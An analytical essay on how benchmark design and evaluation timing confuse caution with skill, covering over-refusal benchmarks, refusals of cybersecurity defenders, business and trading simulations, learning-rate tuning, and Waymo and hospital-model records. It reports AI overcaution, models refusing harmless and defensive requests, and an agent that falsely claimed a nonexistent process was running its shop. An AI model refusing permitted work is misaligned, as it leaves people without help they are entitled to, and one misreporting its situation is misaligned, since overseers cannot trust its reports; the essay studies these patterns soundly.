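Refusing on safety grounds usually loses a model points in a test of ability. When Claude Fable 5 refused a request, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how testers handled this. Artificial Analysis found that it happened on about 8% of its tasks, mostly in science, and included the substitute answers in its score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one set of scores that included the substitute answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. It also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

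Safety tests usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the tester gets the harmful help. Lower is better, so a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, gets a perfect score of zero. The measure is useful for finding models that are easy to misuse, but it cannot distinguish a model that recognizes harmful requests from one that refuses everything.

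To tell caution from skill, an evaluator needs to include harmless requests as well. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2025) supplies harmless requests that look harmful, such as questions about medical procedures, historical violence or security research. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous paper under review, reports that across 32 models on OR-Bench, the correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.878. The models therefore differed mostly in how readily they refused anything that looked suspicious, and much less in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

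In the 2026 paper, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench in each of three runs. They subtracted the share of harmless requests refused from the share of harmful ones refused. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers call this "safety calibration", although it measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and does not involve stated probabilities.

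| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 96% | 49% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 90% | 7% | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 8% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78% | 23% | 0.55 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65% | 8% | 0.57 |

o4-mini ranked third of 17 models by attack success rate but fell to 16th when over-refusal was also counted, while GPT-4.1 Mini rose from seventh to first. The two rankings are nearly unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.14 calculated from the published positions, so the paper overstates the difference when it describes them as opposite. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked first by attack success rate and second when over-refusal was counted, which shows that a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests without refusing a large share of the harmless ones.

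With only 100 requests of each kind, the researchers could reliably detect differences of about 0.14 or more. Neighbouring places in the ranking therefore mean little, but the gap of 0.36 between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini is well above that threshold. Three language models judged whether each response was a refusal, which adds some uncertainty because they disagreed on more than a quarter of the sample used to check them. Leaving those cases out barely changed the scores.

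The paper tested whether models that reason at length before answering are safer. A study of 32 models by Li and colleagues had concluded that they generally are, but it used the attack success rate, which covers only harmful requests. When harmless requests were included, reasoning models did no better than comparable ordinary models in four of five families, and clearly worse in two. Qwen3 offers the cleanest comparison because both versions share the same base model. With reasoning turned off, it refused 6.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 15.3 points fewer of the harmless ones. It was therefore better at telling the two apart, since a model that was merely less cautious would have refused fewer of both.

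Whether o4-mini is the worse choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, GPT-4.1 Mini answers six more of the harmful ones and refuses 42 fewer of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1 Mini is therefore better unless one harmful answer is worse than seven needless refusals, as it plainly is when the answer helps with a biological weapon. The choice also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 1% of requests, o4-mini is better only if one harmful answer is worse than about 700 needless refusals. That figure is probably too high for everyday use, because the harmless requests in OR-Bench look suspicious, and models refuse ordinary ones less often.

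A high over-refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks skill. If a harmful answer is W times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/(1 + W), which is 1% for W = 99. A model that is good at judging risk but cannot be certain will then rightly refuse many harmless requests. The attack success rate alone cannot distinguish this model from one that refuses indiscriminately, but the paired test can because it also measures how many harmless requests the model answers.

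### Requests from people defending a network

OR-Bench's harmless requests are test items. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), from the data-labelling company Scale, covers 2,390 real ones, all made by defenders in a US competition where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests outright and gave vague or unusable answers to some of the rest.

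Models refused most often on the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing a system against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to a break-in. They refused none of the requests about reading system logs, a task that involves few attack-related words. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload".

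Campbell concludes that the models react to vocabulary and not to intent. The comparison cannot quite establish that, because requests that mention exploits may also involve riskier tasks. The stronger evidence is that the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side). These phrases made the models more likely to refuse, whereas a model that could recognize a legitimate request should refuse less often when it sees them, or ignore them because anyone can type them.

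All of these requests were harmless, so the study could not detect harmful compliance, whereas the attack success rate cannot detect needless refusals. A model that answered everyone, including attackers, would have had a perfect record. An evaluator would need to test similar requests from attackers to find out whether the models that refused defenders less often were better at judging requests or just more willing to help.

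### Harm an evaluator can read

Developers run safety tests before release, when nobody has yet acted on the answers. If a model writes working instructions for breaking into a bank's network, an evaluator can read them and count the harm without waiting for a break-in. A refusal gives the evaluator nothing comparable to read, and the harm it does depends on what the person would have done with the help, such as fixing a security flaw in a server before an attacker found it. Campbell argues that refusals slow defenders down, but the study counted refusals and did not track what happened to the teams' systems.

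A test that includes harmless requests partly makes up for this by immediately deducting a point for each needless refusal. But it deducts the same amount whether the person wanted to understand the plot of a crime novel or was trying to stop an attack in progress. A test without harmless requests has no such penalty, so it favours the cautious model for the same reason that the clinic's one-month score favours the assistant that flags nobody.

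Relying on real incidents after release could create the opposite bias, in which a permissive model initially looks better than it is. Users notice a refusal immediately, but misuse may go undetected for months or indefinitely, so the first weeks of incidents could understate it.

Both arguments are about timing, which none of these tests measures because each scores its responses only once. o4-mini fell from third place to 16th because the evaluators had added harmless requests, and no time had passed between the two rankings. A direct test would score the same responses again after their consequences were known. That is difficult because developers keep changing their assistants after release, and because nobody may ever see what would have followed from an answer the model refused to give.

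## Controlled runs compared after a short time and a long time

A simulation lets an evaluator run the same world with an agent that acts and with one that does not, which a record of real use does not allow. A simulated year also takes far less than a year to run, so the evaluator can compare short and long horizons. Scoring one run on both day 30 and day 500 would isolate the effect of the scoring date. Most published comparisons instead use separate runs of different lengths, and an agent may plan differently for a longer run.

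### An online shop for a month and for a year

In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) had seven AI models run a simulated online clothing shop. The models set prices, order stock, ship parcels and handle returns, with a limited number of actions in each period. Eleven tasks last 30 to 45 simulated days and one lasts 365. Growth in the shop's net assets makes up 70% of the score, reliable shipping and refunds 20%, and attending every period until the end 10%. The researchers also ran simple scripted managers for comparison.

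| Manager | Short tasks | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |
| Script: sets priorities | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Script: follows a checklist | 0.638 | 0.74 |
| Script: ships everything, decides nothing | 0.463 | 0.42 |
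| Script: attends but never acts | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The short-horizon and full-year rankings of models have a correlation of 0.75, so Raghuvanshi and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that the short-horizon order "does not carry over". The top four models are within 0.01 of each other over the full year, so their order means little. The main changes are that Gemini fell from fifth place to last and Muse rose from last to fifth.

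Gemini's fall seems to come from a malfunction rather than from caution. In four of its nine full-year runs, it claimed that a background process was running the shop and waited for it, though no such process existed. It scored about 0.1 in those runs, the same as a manager who attends but never acts. In the other five, it kept working and averaged 0.799, well above its short-task score. Caution had looked like a possible reason because Gemini never ordered any stock in 41 of its 99 short runs. Opening stock can last a shop a month but hardly a year, so a manager who never orders should do worse in a longer test.

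The two set-ups differed in more than length. The models ran the short tasks in an agent program called goose, and the full year in Claude Code, with automatic summaries of earlier work and more room for reasoning. The full-year task had no sudden shocks, while most of the short ones did. The change in software doesn't affect the scripts, which are the same programs at both lengths, and their average order did not change.

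The shorter horizon doesn't favor doing nothing here. An absent manager scores 0 at either length, and one who attends without acting scores 0.1, because business growth is measured from what that manager achieves. The best scripts already earn more than this manager within a month. Inaction does harm even in the short tasks, because unshipped orders lead to fines and lost sales.

### A start-up over 50 and 500 days

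A new company has to spend money before it earns any, so early inaction looks much better. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated software company with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left after 500 days, and a company whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt. Each of the 16 models had three runs.

In the best run, by Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and ended at $12.6 million. An idle company would pay only for its server capacity. Chen and colleagues do not give the price of the cheapest tier, but a forecast that Fable wrote late in this run appears to allow $9,310 a week for capacity, with about 7,000 customers. If an idle company paid no more than that, its cash would be at least:

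| Cash | Day 30 | Day 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle company (estimate) | $960,000 | $335,000 |
| Fable's best run | $626,000 | $12,630,000 |

These columns differ only in date, and the ranking reverses between them. The idle company's result is calculated rather than taken from a run, but its early lead does not depend much on the estimate, because its capacity would have to cost more than $12,000 a day to put it behind Fable on day 30.

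A manager who loses money early isn't necessarily a good one either. One of Fable's three runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. On day 30, an evaluator looking only at cash couldn't tell a sensible investment from a waste of money.

At day 500, the idle company would still have ranked fourth or fifth, because the best runs of twelve of the sixteen models ended with less than $335,000. In its notes, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly recommended spending less and protecting cash, but its best run ended with only $70,620. It had spent money on growth and then cut back, which probably left it with less than if it had done nothing.

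The ranking also depends on the metric. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 rank first by survival because they survived all three of their runs, but none ended any run with more than about $365,000. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks far ahead of them by average cash, with $3.8 million if bankruptcies count as zero. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which favours bold strategies, just as looking only at the winner of a forecasting contest does.

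The researchers also tried a 50-day version and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with, which the researchers take as evidence that most models are weak even at short-term goals. But a profit may not be possible in 50 days, since customers pay monthly and product research can take weeks. By the same estimate, an idle company would end with at least $933,000, and doing very little may be close to the best plan. The researchers' own scripted strategy, which made $15.8 million over 500 days and beat every model, would be a useful comparison at 50 days. Because the instructions changed along with the length, this version does not isolate the effect of the evaluation date.

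Another of their experiments casts doubt on the StoreBench comparison. Fable took fewer turns per simulated day and made less money when they moved it from their own minimal software to Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same when they moved it to OpenAI's Codex. Agent software can therefore change how active a model is, and StoreBench changed the software between its short and long tasks.

### Holding cash in a falling market

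Share trading has no such delay, since a trader's gains and losses appear every day. A short test can still make caution look like skill if the market happens to fall.

Suppose a share gains 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and cash earns nothing. If the monthly returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the share falls in about 45% of months, and a trader who holds only cash then does better than one who owns the share. Holding cash also does better in about 33% of years, but in only about 9% of decades. A falling month contains only one kind of outcome, like the forecasting questions that can settle early only as a "yes", so a trader who foresaw the fall and sold gets the same result as one who never buys anything. A short test chosen at random doesn't favour cash, because the share rises in the other 55% of months, but its result depends more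 on luck than that of a longer test.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested two trading systems built on language models, FinMem and FinAgent. Earlier studies had tested them for about six months on a few well-known companies. In the six months from October 2022, Amazon's shares fell by 13.3%, while a simple rule that trades around the turn of each month returned 0.04%, which looks skilful by comparison. In the long test, from 2004 to 2024, owning Amazon returned 16.0% a year and the same rule returned 1.5%.

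FinMem, running on GPT-4o-mini, gained 2.8% on Amazon in those six months. Its returns were less than a third as volatile as the share, which suggests that it held mostly cash. It lost 7% on Microsoft, which rose by 21%. With the larger GPT-4o model, FinMem lost 20% on Amazon, more than someone who had held the shares. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla, but the retest gave 20% with one model and 5% with the other.

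Li and colleagues conclude that the language-model strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The strategies' long-run averages are consistent with this, at least for FinAgent. On randomly selected companies, it returned 4.5% a year, compared with 6.7% for owning the shares, and its returns were almost as volatile, as we would expect if it invested at the wrong times. FinMem took somewhat less risk and made nothing. The pattern has exceptions. On shares picked for their recent gains, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for owning them.

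If the conclusion is right, the systems' main problem is poor timing, and making them more cautious or bolder throughout would not fix it. They would look timid when tested in a rising market and reckless when tested in a falling one. The direction of the market during the test would matter more than the test's length.

### When past rankings fail without any cash

In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) required every trading agent to stay fully invested, which ruled out cash as an explanation. They paired each of two agent designs with each of two language models and let the four agents learn from market data for 2020 to mid-2026. They froze what each agent had learned and ranked the agents on the same data. They then let the agents trade and keep learning in nine invented futures that run to the end of 2035, including an energy crisis and a debt crisis.

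The historical winner came first in only one of the nine futures, and its median rank was last. The median correlation between the historical ranking and the future ones was −0.80. Of 54 comparisons between pairs of agents, 17 kept the historical order, compared with about 27 expected by chance.

This apparent reversal involves only four agents. Two random orderings of four items have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six, and the nine futures are not independent tests because the same four agents appear in all of them. The historical period was also more than six years long, and the agents had already learned from it, so the test does not compare a short horizon with a long one. The reversal more likely occurred because some agents had fitted the past too closely.

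The agents also lost to a rule that requires no judgment in 31 of 36 runs. The rule spread money equally over the 15 available assets and restored the equal split every ten trading days, for an average total gain of 70%. Spreading the money equally once and leaving it alone gained only 22%. Luo and colleagues warn that the way they built the futures may favour regular rebalancing, so the rule's advantage may be smaller in real markets.

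One agent gained 86% in the energy crisis even though it had discarded every trading signal it had learned and its holdings had drifted towards an equal split. The equal-split rule gained 93% in the same future. Someone who saw only the agent's return would have attributed it to learning, though the agent could have achieved it without learning anything.

### Why short tuning runs choose small steps

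Training a neural network offers a cleaner test of timing, because researchers can repeat a run with only one setting changed. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many steps, each meant to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps. A developer can tune it by trying several values for a short time and keeping the best. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) found that this method selects learning rates that are far too small.

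They explain why with a simplified model, the noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl that curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, and the aim is to reach the bottom. Each step relies on a small sample of data, so it heads for a point somewhat away from the true bottom. In a direction with curvature h and noise variance σ², a step with learning rate α changes the average squared distance from the bottom, A, to

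(1 − αh)²A + (αh)²σ²

The first term is the remaining distance and the second is the error that the noise adds. Big steps add a lot of noise in steep directions, where h is large, while small steps make hardly any progress in gentle ones.

In a version with only two directions, the steep direction has a curvature of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and the gentle one has a curvature of 0.01 and a noise variance of 100. The noise is larger where the curve is gentler, as Wu and colleagues assume. At the start, the steep direction contributes 0.5 to the loss and the gentle one 2.

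| Loss above the minimum | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps throughout (0.1) | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| Large steps throughout (1) | 2.46 | 2.14 | 1.84 | 0.77 |
| Large for 80 steps, then small | 2.46 | 2.14 | 1.84 | 0.42 |

Small steps lead until step 14 because they quickly reduce the noise in the steep direction. Large steps then lead because they have made more progress in the gentle direction. Each row is a single run checked at several times, so the time of the check alone changes the ranking. The best plan takes large steps first and removes the noise at the end, but for the first 80 steps its results are identical to those of using large steps throughout.

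Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. When they picked the best learning rate for the next step at every step, the final loss was 63.86. The best constant learning rate reached 42.19, and a schedule tuned for the final loss reached 4.25. The bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, picking the best learning rate for the next step also gives the best final loss.

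The same thing happened with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Schedules tuned over short periods did better at first and then fell behind. After 20,000 steps, the training loss with a schedule tuned for 100 steps was more than a thousand times higher than with one tuned for all 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large language models, although training those models is also noisy.

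A short trial favors small steps only when it includes the noise that large steps cause. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues removed this noise by using the same sample of data for every step of the short trial. The tuning method then chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

The experiment isolates the effect of the evaluation date better than the business simulations do, and it shows that evaluating early can favor caution. But a learning rate is a setting, not a judgment about individual cases, so the experiment does not compare a cautious system with one that is better at telling cases apart.

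### When a short horizon makes risk pay

A short horizon can also make risk-taking the best choice for an agent that is about to run out of resources. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose budgets grow with gains and shrink with losses. An agent must stop when its budget reaches zero, and it bears no loss beyond that point.

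Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. With one reply left and a budget of 10, it can lose at most 10 points, however badly the reply turns out:

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90%: +10, 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95%: +10, 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

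The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant does best by giving the very detailed one because it ignores most of the possible loss of 100. Increasing that loss would not help, since the assistant would still lose only 10.

With many replies left, running out of patience also means losing everything the assistant could have earned later, so it is worth asking safe questions first to build up the budget. In this example, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 replies. With a large enough budget, it chooses the reply with the best true average.

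A short horizon favors small learning rates because large training steps do their damage immediately and bring most of their benefit later. It has the opposite effect on the assistant, whose risky answer usually brings its reward at once. The answer's main drawback for the assistant is the loss of future rewards, which doesn't apply when there are no later rewards to lose.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove what a perfectly rational agent would do if it knew its budget and horizon. They do not rank systems at different dates. Their result on risk-seeking applies to small budgets, so it does not imply that CEO-Bench's 50-day version rewards gambling from the start, when every company has $1 million. But a company that is almost out of cash near the last day has little to lose, because bankruptcy leaves it with zero however large its debts. If the evaluator ranks each model by the best of its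 three runs, a failed gamble does even less harm to the model's rank.

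## Records of deployed systems over months and years

Researchers can't rerun a deployed product's history with one thing changed, as they can with a simulated company, and developers keep altering the product while it is in use. But real records include harms that nobody thought to simulate. For driverless cars, hospital prediction models and chat assistants, these records now cover enough time to compare an early evaluation with a later one. No published record in these fields appears to follow a cautious system and a discriminating one side by side from release onward.

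### Before anything has gone wrong

A company may report that its driverless cars have never killed anyone. How much this means depends on how far they have driven. Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

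Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

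Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to go without a single death to show that they were no more dangerous than people. Less serious outcomes are more common and need fewer miles:

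| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with none, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row is larger because a car that is only 20% safer will still have crashes, and the evaluator has to tell two similar crash rates apart. That row's figure assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

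An early count of deaths can therefore make a reckless company look safe. Human drivers would average 0.08 deaths over 7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have no deaths over that distance about 93% of the time. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have none nearly half the time. The evaluator has to wait because deaths are rare, whereas with loans the wait is for bad ones to default. If the company could drive 275 million miles in its first week, the evaluator would not need to wait any longer.

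Waiting can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that if the data fail to show that a safer car is safer, people go on being hurt in crashes it could have prevented. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, cites another RAND study, a modelling study in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. A count of a company's own crashes doesn't include the harm caused by waiting, so a company that never put its cars on the road would have a perfect record.

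### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo has published comparisons with human drivers at several points, so we can check whether the early ones held up:

| Driverless miles | Up to | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 85% fewer | Not given | Not given |
| 170 million | December 2025 | 82% fewer | 83% fewer | 92% fewer |
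| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| 271 million | June 2026 | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 95% fewer |

The top row shows what Waymo (2023) announced at the time. An evaluator who relied on it would have correctly concluded that the cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, gives the underlying rate as 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That is about three crashes, and human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. Luck could move the percentage by several points, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) quotes the published version of the study as finding a reduction of 80%. But luck could hardly turn 20 crashes into three, so a small early sample can be enough to show a difference this large.

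The same evaluator could have drawn no useful conclusions about serious injuries. At the current human rate, 7.1 million miles would produce about 1.5 serious-injury crashes, and a fleet no better than average would have none about a fifth of the time. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) reported the first statistical conclusions about more serious crashes, at 56.7 million miles.

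By June 2026 there was more to go on. Waymo gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which we can work out the counts:

| Outcome, over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |

The largest percentage reduction is based on just three crashes, the fewest of any category. That count could be low by chance. The true average for that distance could be as high as nine, the top of the 95% interval, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

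The total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not settle the question of deaths. Their figure applies only to miles with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a statistical test. Kalra and Paddock also use a national average for the human rate. Waymo (2026) found that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in another US urban area. The number of miles needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so it varies just as widely.

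Waymo's early insurance record correctly indicated a safety benefit but overstated its size. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims in Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, and Waymo describes such claims as "completely eliminated" over that distance. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 0.8 claims per million miles. By 25 million miles, some claims had been made, and the reduction was 92%.

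These figures are not a clean test of how the evaluation date affects results. Each total includes the miles from earlier totals, and Waymo pools every version of its software, so the 2026 total covers versions that the 2023 total did not. Waymo has also added cities, and a stable percentage could hide improvements in the software if the new streets are harder to drive.

### How much do the chosen roads explain?

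Waymo decides where its cars drive, much as a model might select which questions to answer. A fleet that stayed on easy streets could beat the average driver without driving well. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts raise this objection because the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

The obvious remedy is to compare the cars with people driving in the same places. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) reports that earlier studies matched the two groups only by county, and describes a way to match them more finely. In its published comparison, Waymo now gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and leaves freeways out of the human figures.

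Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, also matched the hour and the day, using traffic data for the four counties where Waymo drove most. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., when they are two to six times the average, depending on the type of crash and the day. Waymo, a taxi service, does much of its driving at night and in dense areas. People who drove in the same places at the same times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with human drivers under those conditions, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 127 million miles.

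So the cars drove in harder places and at harder times than the average driver. Easy conditions could still explain the result if they came from something the researchers did not match, such as which streets the cars use within a neighbourhood. But the cars had 82% fewer crashes, or 18% of the human rate, so the unmatched conditions would have to make driving more than five times as safe for anyone. That seems unlikely on streets in the same districts at the same hours.

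Waymo employs most of these researchers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own study using mileage data from Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. For injuries alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. An evaluator who had started with Austin would have seen no advantage.

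It is hard to tell how much of the record reflects driving skill, for two reasons. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it is easier than beating a careful driver. The cars can also contact a human agent in confusing situations, which is a form of abstention. This might be a sensible arrangement, but it means the crash rate reflects the whole service, including the human helpers, and not the software alone.

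The types of crash offer some evidence on caution. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes, against 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up 17% of the human total but 48% of Waymo's. A car that brakes whenever it is unsure would get hit from behind more often, so caution could explain the larger share. The share could equally be larger because Waymo's cars avoid most other crashes, and the published totals do not separate the cars that hit another vehicle from those that were hit. Even if the cars do brake more, they had fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers would have had.

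Caution has other drawbacks that a crash rate doesn't measure. A taxi that takes a long detour to avoid a difficult junction, or stops and blocks a lane until help arrives, may still have no crashes on its record. If another car hits the stopped taxi, the crash rate includes the collision but not the delay to other traffic.

It would help to compare Waymo with a bolder or more cautious rival. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised self-driving cars, and the driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise. That study is the closest to a side-by-side record, though it groups cars by operator rather than by how cautious they were. It is hard to extend because, according to IIHS, the other companies do not publish their driverless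 mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage but cannot show which company crashes more often.

### The freeway pause of November 2026

A comparison on matched roads applies only to the roads that the cars use. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets because its cars have driven few freeway miles. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues have calculated human crash rates on freeways for later studies to use.

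On 11 November 2026, before any such study of freeway driving could produce results, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that the DMV also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, mentions a widely shared video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold traffic back.

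Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so a crash count would not have included them. The DMV could act early because it looked at what the cars did instead of waiting for someone to get hurt, much as a safety tester reads a dangerous answer before anyone has used it.

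The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made changes in response. If cars seldom meet a closed freeway lane, a few weeks without an incident after such a fix are weak evidence that it worked, for the same reason that 7 million miles without a death are weak evidence of safety. The street record remains good evidence about city streets, and the pause does not contradict it. But the 271 million miles barely included freeway roadworks, so anyone who took them as proof that the cars could handle those was extrapolating.

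### Hospital models that drift

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of some outcome, such as kidney failure or death after surgery. Researchers usually report how well a model tells apart patients with and without the outcome (its *discrimination*) separately from its calibration. The standard measure of discrimination is the *c-statistic*, also called the AUC or AUROC. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which followed models in several hospitals, used the c-statistic because it does not depend on how common the illness is.

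A model's risk estimates can become less accurate over time even if it still ranks patients equally well. In 2017, Davis and colleagues published a study of models that predicted kidney injury among patients in US veterans' hospitals. They built the models on data from 2003, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks, and tested them on each later period up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the c-statistic stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Meanwhile, kidney injuries fell from 7.7% of patients to 6.2%, and more patients had cancer or diabetes.

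The same article describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The data covered 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk of death was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, although the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

A drift of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated at launch, when it gives a quarter of patients a 20% risk and the rest 4%. A rival gives everyone 8%, the base rate. Treatment then improves until every patient's risk is only 40% of what it was, but nobody updates either model:

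| Brier score | At launch | After the risks have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 8% | 0.0736 | 0.0333 |
| Says 20% and 4% | 0.0688 | 0.0342 |
| Always says 3.2% (recalibrated) | – | 0.0310 |
| Says 8% and 1.6% (recalibrated) | – | 0.0302 |

The model that can tell patients apart starts ahead of one that gives every patient the same forecast and ends up behind it. It still ranks the patients correctly, but its high forecasts are now further from the truth than the constant forecast is. If every risk falls in the same proportion, the constant forecast moves ahead once fewer than half of the forecast events happen, the same crossing point as when an evaluator counts "not yet" as "no".

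EuroSCORE seems to have gone from more accurate to less accurate than giving every patient its average forecast. Deaths were 73% of the number it forecast at the start of the study and 37% at the end. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it assumes that EuroSCORE overestimated every patient's risk in the same proportion, which is unlikely.

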